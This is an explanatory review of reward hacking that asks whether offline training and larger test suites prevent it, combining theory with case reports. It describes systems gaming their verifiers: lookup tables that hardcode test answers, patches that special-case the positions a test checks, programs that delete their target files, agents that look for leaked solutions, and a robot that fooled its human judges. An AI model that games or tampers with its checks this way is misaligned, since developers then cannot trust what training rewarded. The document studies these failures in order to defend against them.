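# Do offline training and added tests prevent reward hacking?

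## What reward hacking is, and the two proposed defences

Reward hacking occurs when a machine-learning system earns a high reward without doing the task its designers intended. It arises in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task, a scoring procedure grades the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Because the algorithm uses only the score, it strengthens a shortcut as much as an intended solution that scores equally well.

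Most scores are stand-ins for something harder to measure. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists user ratings as a stand-in for helpful conversation and passing tests as a stand-in for working code. The difference between what is rewarded and what the designers want is called the specification gap. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) deliberately created such a gap in a traffic simulator. They wanted short journeys, but they rewarded a model that controlled cars joining a motorway for high average speed. Smaller models learned to merge, but larger models learned to stop their cars before the junction so that the far more numerous cars on the main road didn't have to slow down. This raised average speed, but it also raised average journey time because the passengers in the stopped cars were stuck.

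For the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at firms that build training tasks, who consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality. The two common defences are to train "offline", a word that covers two quite different practices, and to add tests to the check that gives the reward. How much either one helps depends on how a model is getting past the check. This is easiest to see in coding, where most of the recent evidence comes from.

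### Inside a coding environment

A training environment consists of the task, tools, files and scoring code used to train a model. The verifier is the code that decides whether an attempt earns a reward. In coding, the verifier is usually a test suite, which runs a program on a set of inputs and compares the results with the expected ones.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues introduced the usual format in *SWE-bench* (2023), a benchmark whose design developers have since reused for training. From about 90,000 proposed changes to 12 popular Python projects, they kept 2,294 that the maintainers had accepted, that resolved a reported issue, and that came with tests. Each task starts from the project as it was just before the change. The model receives the issue text (195 words on average) and the whole codebase (438,000 lines on average), and it edits the files. The verifier then runs two groups of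 tests. The first group fails on the old version and passes with the maintainers' change, so it checks whether the model fixed the problem. The second, a median of 51 tests per task, checks whether the model broke anything that already worked. The maintainers' own change, about 33 lines on average, is the reference solution, meaning the known correct answer.

Running the tests before and after applying the reference solution shows that they can tell those two versions of the project apart, but not that they will correctly judge the version the model submits. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team, describes this procedure and acknowledges that it does not by itself guarantee that the tests match the instructions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an additional, stricter review to find tests that a trivial or incomplete program could pass.

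A verifier can accept a wrong solution (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). Reward hacking depends on false positives, but false negatives matter too, because a developer who adds tests can easily add some that reject correct solutions. The Qwen Team found tasks whose tests passed only if the output reproduced a typing error from the original code.

### Three tests, then a hundred more

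Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts a list of numbers, and the verifier tests it on [3, 1, 2], [5, 4] and [9, 7, 8]. A program can pass all three tests and earn the full reward without sorting anything. It stores the three correct answers in a table and returns the matching answer when it receives one of the test lists. It returns any other list unchanged.

Less blatant failures also pass. A program that compares numbers as text will put 10 before 9, and the tests won't catch the error if none of them contains a two-digit number. Such a program looks like an honest attempt, and may well be one.

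MBPP, a widely used set of short Python problems, has test suites this thin, with about three tests per task. An extended version has about 105. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, points out that a verifier's random mistakes tend to average out over many attempts, whereas a thin suite with a gap in its tests accepts the same wrong program every time and so keeps rewarding it.

Adding a hundred tests, on lists of various lengths, with repeated values, negative numbers and numbers above nine, would catch both the lookup table and the program that compares numbers as words. Writing a real sort may then be the easiest way to pass. The tests would still miss any error that the hundred lists don't trigger. For example, if none of the lists is longer than twenty items, a program that breaks at twenty-one still passes.

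What the tests check matters as well as how many there are. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs by mutation and selection, describes an automatic repair system called GenProg that was meant to fix a buggy sorting program. The tests measured whether the output was in order, and GenProg made the program return an empty list every time. An empty list is never out of order, so the program would also have passed a hundred more tests of that kind. A test that the output contained the same numbers as the input would have caught the problem.

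The extra tests are also much less effective if the model can read them while it works, because it can extend the table from three entries to 103 and still pass. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, found closely similar behaviour in real data, in two patches that had passed their tests. One recognised the random inputs that its test would generate and returned answers from a stored table. The other made an exception for the one position in a nested data structure that the test checked.

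Adding tests doesn't help if the program can alter the checker. A program that can rewrite the tests or the expected results gets the same score against 103 tests as against three. The 2018 collection also describes a case in which experimenters scored evolved programs by how closely their output matched target files. Perfect scores suddenly appeared because one program had deleted the targets.

### Three gaps

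The sorting function can therefore go wrong in three ways that need different remedies. The tests can miss cases or check the wrong property. The agent can have access to the answers, through a readable test file or a copy of the reference solution. Or the agent can alter the checker.

Published taxonomies tend to have two categories, but they divide them differently. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, separates "solution contamination", where a model obtains information that gives away the answer, from "grader gaming", where it exploits a flaw in the scoring. Thin coverage and a checker open to tampering would both count as grader gaming. *One to More, More to One* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, contrasts solution leakage with "verifier exploitation", meaning changing or bypassing the tests or the machinery that runs them. Thin coverage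 doesn't clearly fit either of that paper's categories.

Distinguishing the three problems matters because each has its own remedy. More and better tests address thin coverage, and removing copies of the answer addresses answers in reach. Running the checker outside the agent's workspace protects it from tampering. In *One to More, More to One*, for example, the evaluator applies only the agent's source code changes to a fresh copy of the project, then adds the tests. The pipeline in *LEGO-RL* (2026) likewise withholds the tests until grading and reverses any edits the agent made to test files.

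Copying a fix from the project's later history counts as reward hacking here, even though the fix may work perfectly, because the designers wanted the model to learn to repair code and copying does not exercise that skill. For evaluations, NIST similarly bases a measurement's validity on whether the solution violated the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood or should have understood. The Qwen Team uses the term more narrowly, for cases where an agent actively exploits leaked information, and treats an incorrect program that passes a weak test as an ordinary false positive. That distinction in behaviour is reasonable, but the verifier rewards both, so training reinforces both.

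### Two meanings of "offline"

In reinforcement learning research, "offline" usually means learning from a fixed record of attempts, with no new interaction. *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial by Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), uses the term this way. The hope is that offline training will stop a model from searching for reward hacks. In ordinary training, a model may stumble on the lookup table, collect the reward, and use the table more and more often. A model that learns from a fixed record cannot try anything itself, so it cannot discover by experiment that the table earns reward.

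The same restriction also has a drawback. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, explains that the learner does not know the consequences of actions missing from the record and cannot check its guesses by trying them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, says the method's safety depends on what the dataset covers. A more basic problem is that a verifier scored the recorded attempts, and if it accepted a lookup table, the record marks that lookup table as a success. The patches that Rajan describes came from such a record, a public collection of attempts that had already been used to train a coding model. Its makers had kept each attempt because it passed its tests.

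"Offline" can also mean that the model trains in a sealed environment, which has no network access and whose builders have removed the known copies of the answer. The model still tries actions and is rewarded for what works. Sealing is meant to prevent solution leakage, in which the agent can reach the answer somewhere, such as in later project history or a cache. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) names this as a recurring failure in training on coding tasks. Sealing does not help when the tests cover too few cases. A model without network access can still pass the three sorting tests by writing a table of the three expected outputs. Sealing also does not remove an answer that the model memorised in earlier training, or a copy that nobody knew was there.

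The two practices are independent. A team can record attempts on machines with full network access and then train on the recordings, or it can train by live trial and error inside a sealed machine. A report that a model was trained "offline" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the practice.

### What each kind of evidence can show

The evidence on these defences comes in several kinds, which support different conclusions. A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions. For instance, the theorem on hackable rewards concerns when a stand-in reward can rise while the true one falls, but it does not show how often this will happen in real training runs. A case report shows that a particular hack happened, and so is possible, but people write up the striking cases, so a collection of reports cannot be used to estimate how often hacking occurs.

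Controlled experiments come closest to showing whether a defence works. Zhang trained the same models on the same tasks, with the same random seeds and computing budget, and changed only the test suite that determined the reward, so any reliable difference between the two arms comes from the suite. Such an experiment also needs held-out tests, which play no part in the reward, because a high score on the reward tests could itself result from hacking. The main weakness of Zhang's experiment is its small scale, since the models had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and trained for 400 steps. As in the traffic simulation, a larger model may find a hack that a smaller one misses.

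Audits examine the test suites directly. Rajan calls a task hackable if its tests accept a patch that behaves differently from the reference solution. The audit had a language model try to write such patches, and a stronger model found more than twice as many hackable tasks in the same sample. A hackable task is therefore better defined as one whose verifier accepts at least one wrong solution that a named attacker can find, and a low count may only mean that the attacker was weak. An audit also doesn't show whether a model in training would ever produce the patch. Studies that attack a verifier, repair it and attack it again have the same limit. They report an attack success rate, which is how often deliberate attempts to pass without doing the task succeed. A fall in that rate shows that the repair stops attacks the researchers tried.

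Developers' reports are the main source on large models under real training conditions, but they are hard to interpret. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports merging hundreds of fixes to its environments during one training run, and nobody can work out afterwards which of them mattered. Companies also choose what to publish.

Finally, researchers can put a finished model into a sealed environment and watch what it does. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) did this with 20 hard tasks, blocking the network and removing all later project history, and counted attempts to find the answer anyway. A test like this can show that a model tries to find the answer, but not where it learned to do so. Gui believes the models learned it in training environments that leaked answers, which seems plausible, but the study did not observe any training. The environment was also read-only, so the study could not test whether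 the same models would have altered a checker.

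## What can be proved about tests and fixed data

Most proofs about reward hacking concern policies. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model writing code, that means the probability of each program it could write for a given task. Training moves the model to a policy that earns more reward, and the mathematical question is when this can make the model worse at the real task.

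Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compared a true reward, which captures what the designers want, with a proxy reward, which is used in training. They called the pair hackable if there are two policies, A and B, such that A's average total reward is strictly higher than B's under the proxy but strictly lower under the true reward.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, this proxy reward is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. If the robot earns reward for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable, but the robot can still collect the full reward without ever cleaning the kitchen. "Unhackable"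 means only that a higher proxy score never comes with a lower true score, so it doesn't guarantee that the robot will do the whole job.

### One false positive is enough

The sorting task from the previous section shows how demanding the definition is. Suppose the three-test verifier is the proxy and a model can write a real sort, a lookup table or a program that fails the tests. A policy that writes the real sort half the time and the failing program the other half earns an average reward of 0.5 and is right half the time. A policy that always writes the lookup table earns 1 and is never right. The pair is therefore hackable, because the tests accept one wrong program.

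Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. Over all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them is constant. The proof is short for policies that can remember what they did earlier. Suppose two non-constant rewards are unhackable. Then some policy is best on both, and another is worst on both. Tossing a weighted coin at the start to choose between these two gives a range of mixtures from worst to best. Any other policy matches exactly one mixture on the first reward and exactly one on the second. If those two mixtures differ, the mixture halfway between them scores higher than the policy on one reward and lower on the other, which makes the pair hackable. So the two mixtures must always be the same, which means the two rewards rank all policies identically.

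The result also holds for policies without memory, and for some smaller sets that might seem safer, such as all policies within a fixed distance of the best proxy score or all nearly deterministic policies. In general, it holds for any set containing a policy that can be adjusted slightly in any way without leaving the set.

Adding tests to a suite therefore cannot make the verifier unhackable in the strict sense unless it removes every error. More tests can still make hacks rarer and harder to find.

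### Restricting the policies

For finite sets of policies, by contrast, Skalse and colleagues proved that, for any true reward and almost any such set, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. They start from the true reward and gradually change it into one that reverses the order of some pair of policies. The two policies must tie before their order reverses, and the reward at the first tie is the proxy. The original theorem fails if the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each situation) all lie on a single line, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added the missing condition.

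The sorting task has such a set, which contains three policies: one always writes the real sort, one always writes the table, and one always writes the failing program. The tests and the true reward never rank two of these policies in opposite orders, because the tests give the real sort and the table the same reward, and ties don't count. The pair is therefore unhackable on this set, although the tests also don't favour the real sort over the table. With several tasks, this protection disappears, because a model that solves one task and fails another scores lower on the tests than a model that writes lookup tables for both, but has a higher true reward.

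Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers who optimise rewards must prevent reward hacking by limiting the set of possible policies or by limiting optimisation. Fixed data could help limit the set of policies, because an algorithm that keeps the model close to recorded attempts rules out many of them. If none of those attempts used a lookup table, the algorithm may rule out the policies on which the tests and the true reward disagree.

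The theorem shows that some unhackable proxy exists for a finite set of policies, but not that a given test suite is one. The set of all policies close to the recorded attempts is usually infinite and has volume, so the impossibility result applies to it too. Restricting the policy to this set helps only if the set happens to exclude the hacks.

### The arithmetic of added tests

Adding tests changes the proxy but not the set of policies. Suppose a program gives the wrong output on a fraction e of inputs, and a developer draws n test inputs independently and at random. The program passes each test with probability 1 − e, so it passes all n with probability (1 − e)^n. The table uses the suite sizes from the previous section, 3 and 105 tests.

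| Share of inputs the program gets wrong | Chance of passing 3 tests | Chance of passing 105 tests | Tests needed for a 99% chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 90% | 4,603 |
| 1% | 97% | 35% | 459 |
| 5% | 86% | 0.5% | 90 |
| 20% | 51% | practically 0 | 21 |

The longer suite catches almost every program that is wrong on a fifth of inputs, but it will probably miss one that is wrong on a thousandth. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017), a book on concurrent software, applies the same formula to bugs that appear only occasionally. It recommends finding a targeted test that makes the bug much more likely to appear. If a sorting program breaks on lists longer than twenty items, and only one random list in a thousand is that long, one deliberately long list will expose the bug more reliably than thousands of random ones.

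Training also produces many candidates. Of 1,000 wrong programs that each fail on 5% of inputs, about 857 would pass 3 tests and about 5 would pass 105. The added tests remove most of the wrong programs, but training reinforces the 5 that remain along with the correct ones. The wrong programs' share of the reward depends on how many correct programs the model wrote. If it wrote 1,000 correct programs, the 5 wrong ones receive about half a percent of the reward. If the task is so hard that it wrote only one correct program, the wrong ones receive five-sixths.

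These survivors are a different problem from random grading errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a verifier that accepts wrong answers at one rate and rejects correct ones at another. If it accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, a wrong answer earns 0.1 on average and a correct one 0.8. Correct answers still earn more, and a developer who knows the two rates can rescale the rewards to remove the bias. This correction assumes that errors are random, but a fixed test suite makes the same errors every time, and its average error rate doesn't show which wrong programs it always accepts. Drawing new tests for every attempt would make the errors more random, but the developer would then need correct answers for all the new inputs.

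### Programs built around the tests

The formula (1 − e)^n assumes that the program doesn't depend on the tests. The lookup table breaks this assumption. It is wrong on almost every input, so the formula gives it a nearly zero chance of passing three tests, but it always passes.

The same problem arises even when no test file can be read, because the reward carries information about the tests. Statisticians have studied it in machine-learning competitions, where entrants repeatedly submit models, see their scores on a hidden dataset and adjust. According to *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017), the usual guarantees fail because this process makes the models depend on the hidden data.

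According to the machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), if k candidates are chosen in advance and scored on n hidden examples, the gap between the measured score and the real one grows roughly as √(log k / n). If each candidate can depend on earlier scores, the gap can be exponentially worse in k, and there is no useful guarantee once k reaches about n. Ignoring constant factors, 1,000 candidates and 105 tests give a gap of about 0.26 in the first case and no guarantee in the second.

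Reinforcement learning is the second case, since each round of rewards shapes the next round of attempts. The worst case need not occur. How close training comes to it depends on how much each reward reveals about the tests. A single pass-or-fail result for the whole suite reveals less than a separate result for each test, and a test file that the model can read reveals all of its tests at once.

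### Pessimism in learning from fixed data

Learning from a fixed record breaks this loop, but the record has statistical problems of its own. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) explain the main one in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* with a simple example of choosing between actions. If the record contains many actions and some appear only once, one of those will probably have a high reward by luck, and an algorithm that picks the action with the highest recorded average will choose it.

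Their remedy is pessimism, which means subtracting a penalty from the estimated value of each action, with a larger penalty for actions that have less data. Suppose the penalty is 1 divided by the square root of the number of times the action was recorded. An action recorded 100 times with an average reward of 0.7 gets a value of 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. An action recorded once with a reward of 1 gets 1 − 1 = 0, so the algorithm chooses the first.

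For a task of H steps, the standard guarantee is

loss ≤ 2 × (Γ₁ + Γ₂ + … + Γ_H)

The loss is how much less reward the learned policy earns than the best possible one. Each Γ is the penalty at that step, averaged over the situations the best policy would reach and the actions it would take. The penalties must be large enough to cover the estimation error with high probability. The factor of 2 arises because the estimate for a good action may already be too low by Γ before the algorithm subtracts another Γ. Poor actions do not add to the loss, since their penalised values never exceed their real ones.

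The bound depends only on how well the data covers the best policy's path. Jin and colleagues also showed that, when rewards and transitions are linear in known features and the data covers that path well enough, the loss shrinks with the square root of the number of recorded attempts, so four times as much data halves it.

The theorem assumes that the recorded rewards are the ones the algorithm is supposed to maximise. If those rewards came from a verifier with three tests, "the best policy" means the one that does best on those three tests. Pessimism would steer the model away from a lookup table that appears once in the record. But a table that appears 100 times and always earns 1 would get a value of 0.9, and the algorithm would choose it over the honest action worth 0.6.

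### Errors in the recorded rewards

Suppose the recorded reward differs from the true reward by at most d at each step. Over H steps, the two totals for any policy then differ by at most Hd. The truly best policy may look worse than it is by Hd, and an inferior policy may look better than it is by Hd, so an algorithm that picks the winner according to the record can lose up to 2Hd of true reward. With pessimism, the full bound becomes

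loss ≤ 2 × (Γ₁ + Γ₂ + … + Γ_H) + 2Hd

where the penalties now follow the path of the policy that is best by the recorded reward. More data shrinks the first part but does nothing to the second, because further recordings repeat the same errors. In a task of 50 steps with rewards between 0 and 1, an error of 0.1 per step allows a loss of up to 10 out of a possible 50. Coding tasks usually pay a single reward of 0 or 1 at the end, and a false positive is then an error of 1, the whole reward. The bound gives no protection in that case.

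Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) show in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* that even rare errors can do a lot of damage if they are concentrated. If there are 100 combinations of situation and action, at least one makes up no more than 1% of the data. An adversary who can falsify 1% of the data can therefore falsify every reward for that combination, and no algorithm can then tell whether the combination is good. They prove that the loss grows with the number of combinations, the number of steps and the share of falsified data, even if the adversary changes only the rewards. They also prove that when coverage is incomplete, no algorithm can adapt to an unknown share of corruption. The errors in a thin test suite are concentrated in a similar way, although the suite isn't an adversary.

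Fixed data can nevertheless protect against a wrong reward if the recorded behaviour is good. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm keeps the model within the situations and actions in the data, whatever rewards the record contains. If every policy that stays there is nearly optimal, the model learns to do well even from wrong rewards, which they also measured in experiments. They call the method doubly robust because either correct rewards or well-chosen data is enough. They also warn that data can be biased the wrong way, and that wider coverage can make the method more sensitive to a bad reward. For coding, this suggests that a record of carefully reviewed attempts offers much more protection than one filtered only by whether each attempt passed its tests.

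Some methods use the recorded data to build a simulator and train the model inside it, which brings back trial and error. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a result like that of Skalse and colleagues for this setting. Over any set of policies with volume, an imperfect simulator will rank some pair of policies in the wrong order, except in trivial cases. The paper also shows that large mistakes are avoidable over short tasks. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the simulator's predictions of what happens next are off by at most 1% in probability. If the task's effective length is at most 11 steps, one policy cannot score more than one full step's reward above another in the simulator and more than one full step's reward below it in reality. Making the simulator 100 times more accurate extends this limit to about 101 steps.

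### Staying close to a trusted policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that the definition used by Skalse and colleagues is too strict to be useful, since almost no realistic proxy meets it. In their account, designers choose a proxy that tracks the real goal under some ordinary behaviour. In the traffic simulator described earlier, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys when cars behave like human drivers. This no longer holds when the controlled cars stop on the slip road, which human drivers hardly ever do.

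Their definition therefore refers to a base policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A proxy is r-correlated if it has a correlation of r > 0 with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. Unlike the earlier definition, this one sets a threshold for how badly a policy must do to count as reward hacking.

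They then prove a guarantee for any policy that takes no action in any situation where the base policy never would:

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are relative to the base policy, in units of each reward's standard deviation under that policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much the new policy differs from the base policy in the situations it reaches and the actions it takes there. If r is 0.8, the proxy gain is 1 and χ² is 1, the true reward rises by at least 0.5. If χ² is 4 instead, the bound falls to −0.25, so the true reward is no longer guaranteed to rise.

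The remedy that follows is to train on the proxy reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy. Chatbot developers already use a similar penalty, but it compares only action probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues show that this is not enough in general for tasks with many steps. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step was close to the base policy on that measure, but over time it left patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalizing differences in the situations reached would catch this. In the traffic simulator, the true reward (in thousands, where closer to zero is better) was −2.28 for the base policy, −57.38 after training on speed alone, −1.15 with their penalty on situations and actions, and −0.93 after training directly on the true reward.

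These experiments trained models by live trial and error, and the paper leaves learning from fixed data to future work. The guarantee also depends on r, which a developer cannot calculate without knowing the true reward but could estimate by carefully grading a sample of the base model's attempts.

The larger limitation is that the correlation gives no information about behaviour that the base policy never shows. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train against the worst true reward consistent with the known correlation. For actions that the base policy never takes, that worst case is unlimited. For actions it does take, their method gives a better bound, 0.8 instead of 0.5 in the first example above. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, reach a related negative result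 for rewards learned from data. A low enough error in the learned reward guarantees a good policy, but for any fixed level of error there are realistic datasets on which the trained policy can still do badly. Similar problems persist when training includes a penalty of this kind.

### How often hacks occur

None of these theorems gives a rate of hacking. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking", and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that a hackable pair of rewards does not show whether the trained policy will do well or badly. Part of the reason is that the definition treats both kinds of disagreement alike, so a test suite that rejects one correct program is also hackable, although training on it would never push a model towards that program. The theorems also ignore how training searches. A policy that hacks the reward may exist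 but be so unlikely that no training run ever reaches it.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimising a proxy first raises the true reward and then lowers it, using small artificial environments such as grids and trees. They generated a true reward at random, built a series of proxies that differed from it by increasing amounts, and optimised each proxy harder and harder. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases, counting even very small falls. They also derived a rule for stopping training early that provably avoids the fall. This is a version of limiting optimisation, the second route that Skalse and colleagues recommend.

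The 19.3% figure doesn't carry over to coding, where neither the tasks nor the errors in the tests are random. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) argues that hacking has persisted across generations of models because its cause is structural, so fixing one hack at a time will not end it. The impossibility results fit that view, but they would hold whether hacks were common or very rare. How often a particular model hacks depends on which wrong programs it writes. With thin test suites, it doesn't have to search far for one that passes, since Zhang found that models were already writing such programs before reinforcement learning began.

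## Case reports: circuits, simulated bodies and cameras

Researchers have described many examples of systems exploiting faulty rewards. Some of the best documented date from the 1990s, long before anyone trained language models on test suites. Most involve evolutionary algorithms, which start with a set of random candidates, score each one, copy the better scorers with small random changes, and repeat this for hundreds or thousands of generations. As in reinforcement learning, the score alone determines which behaviour survives.

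### A circuit that depended on its chip

In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used an evolutionary algorithm to design an electronic circuit. His paper *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* explains that he tested every candidate on a real chip, not in a simulation, so that the algorithm could use any physical behavior of the silicon. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, which a computer can rewire by loading a new string of bits. He used a corner of 10 by 10 cells, which took 1,800 bits to configure.

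The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output voltage high for one and low for the other. This is easy with a clock, but Thompson supplied no clock and no components outside the chip. Each cell passes on a signal within a few billionths of a second, so the hundred cells had to measure periods about 100,000 times longer than their delays.

To score a candidate, the equipment played five half-second bursts of each tone and compared the circuit's average output voltage for the two. It shuffled the bursts every time, so a circuit could not score well by switching its output on a fixed schedule. The measuring equipment responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, so circuits that merely copied the input to the output earned a small score, and the search got stuck on them. Thompson added two calibration constants that reduced their score to zero.

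The experiment ran for 5,000 generations of 50 candidates each and took two to three weeks. By about generation 4,100 the best circuit did the task without visible error. Thompson then held cells at constant values to see which ones mattered, and found that only 32 of the 100 did. A few of those 32 had no wire carrying a signal to the rest of the circuit, yet the circuit worked less well when he froze them, and freezing one nearly destroyed its performance. He suggested that they acted through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic coupling.

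Later analysis found that these cells lay beside signal paths where tiny delays were critical. Nobody fully explained how the circuit measured time. All its activity stopped while the input was high, but when the input dropped, the output still depended on how long the high period had lasted. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate small chips ever reproduced this.

The chip's temperature stayed within about 5°C of 31°C during the experiment, and the finished circuit worked perfectly over that range. At 43°C and at 23.5°C, its output flickered. When Thompson loaded the same circuit into a different part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and it performed worse on another chip of the same model. After 100 more generations in the new position, the algorithm recovered a perfect score.

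This was not quite reward hacking, since the circuit did distinguish the tones and Thompson had deliberately left the algorithm free to use the chip's physical quirks. He wrote of the temperature range that "no more could reasonably be expected of it". The case matters because it shows the mechanism clearly. The chip and its temperature hardly changed during selection, so selection did not penalize a circuit for relying on them.

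Modern chips of the same model still differ from one another. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, loaded one oscillator, a circuit whose output switches back and forth at a regular rate, onto four such chips in the same room. Its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz, a spread of about 6%. They had designed the oscillator by hand rather than evolving it, so the test measures only how much variation an evolved circuit could come to depend on.

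### The radio

Paul Layzell, who also worked on evolved circuits at Sussex, tried to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator from ten transistors, with no capacitors to set the timing. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes the result. Random circuits of ten transistors almost never oscillate, so a score based on frequency alone would have given the search nothing to build on. Layzell therefore also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was only noise. Each scoring session took 20 samples over 2 milliseconds.

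Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored highly, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was weak and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. They were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers rather than oscillating, with the metal tracks on the circuit board serving as an aerial. The signals stayed steady enough for 2 milliseconds to earn a good score.

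Layzell had anticipated interference from British mains electricity, which runs at 50 Hz, so he counted frequency towards the score only above 60 Hz. The computers' signals were above that limit, and amplifying them raised the score because he had also given credit for amplitude to help the search get started. Developers who give partial credit on a coding task face the same trade-off, because a reward that is easier to learn from is also easier to earn without finishing the task.

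Other circuits also depended on the laboratory. In earlier experiments, some worked only while the oscilloscope stayed plugged in, because it gave the current a path to ground. Some oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Layzell had used high-quality power supplies and filtered the mains extensively, but the tiny disturbances that remained were apparently enough. A sealed training environment fails in the same way if it contains an overlooked route to the answer.

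### Simulated bodies

A simulation would have excluded the radio signals because, as Bird and Layzell point out, it contains only the interactions that its programmer put there. But simulators have errors, and an algorithm that runs thousands of trials in one can come to rely on them.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* includes many such stories. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks and rewarded some of them for swimming. His simulator calculated motion in small steps, which was accurate for ordinary movement but accumulated errors when parts moved very fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, and the errors gave them free energy that pushed them through the water at impossible speeds. After Sims corrected faults like this one, the creatures evolved other ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

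Three years later Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier. The score favoured low stress on the plane and its pilot. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, which made Feldt suspicious. The solutions applied a force so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory and wrapped round to zero, so the simulator recorded a gentle landing for what would have been a terrible one.

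Correcting the simulator does not always solve the problem. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. Their search algorithm placed all the atoms at the same point in space, which their energy model did not rule out. After they corrected the model and ran the search again, it found arrangements that also scored extremely well but broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

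Changing the score can have the same result. Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump, and first measured the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached. This rewarded some tall towers that never moved. He then measured how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground, which was an improvement because a motionless tower would score nothing. But the new winners were tall poles with heavy heads. They tipped over and swung their feet into the air, which increased the measured jump almost tenfold without any jumping.

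### Gaps that only larger policies exploit

In Krcah's case the fault was in the score, not the physics. Pan and colleagues, whose traffic controller held cars back from a motorway, studied such faults systematically. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks covering traffic, epidemic response, insulin treatment and an Atari game. For each reward they trained policies of many sizes, the largest 100 to 10,000 times bigger than the smallest. Five of the nine rewards led to policies that did badly on the true goal. In four of those five, the true reward dropped suddenly once the policy passed a certain size.

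This makes small trials misleading. A developer who tested the average-speed reward on a small traffic policy would have seen cars merging properly and could have concluded that the reward was sound. The precision of the policy's control also mattered. When Pan and colleagues let the policy control acceleration more finely without changing its size, the reward it trained on stayed about level and the true reward fell.

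The total of five depends on what counts as the true goal. In the insulin task, the policy was trained to reduce the patient's health risk, but Pan and colleagues defined the true goal as the lowest expected cost to the patient, including hospital visits. Larger policies reduced the risk further but used more insulin, which made treatment more expensive. Some doctors would call that better treatment. The traffic case is much less debatable, since nobody wants a junction where some cars never move.

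Pan and colleagues also tried to catch bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller policy that people had checked. Each of the three versions of this detector they reported did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one of five tasks. These results suggest that differences in actions alone are an unreliable warning sign, even though staying close to a trusted policy has theoretical support, as described in the previous section.

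### What the camera saw

Some failures arise in how success is measured. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots using a reward learned from human judgments instead of one written by hand. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one that came closer to the goal. A model learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward. In one task, a robot was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it learned to move its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that viewpoint and fooled the people judging the clips.

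OpenAI solved this problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. Collecting more judgments from the same camera without the lines would probably have made things worse, because the extra clips would have contained the same illusion. As with GenProg's sorting tests, changing the kind of evidence was more useful than collecting more of the same kind.

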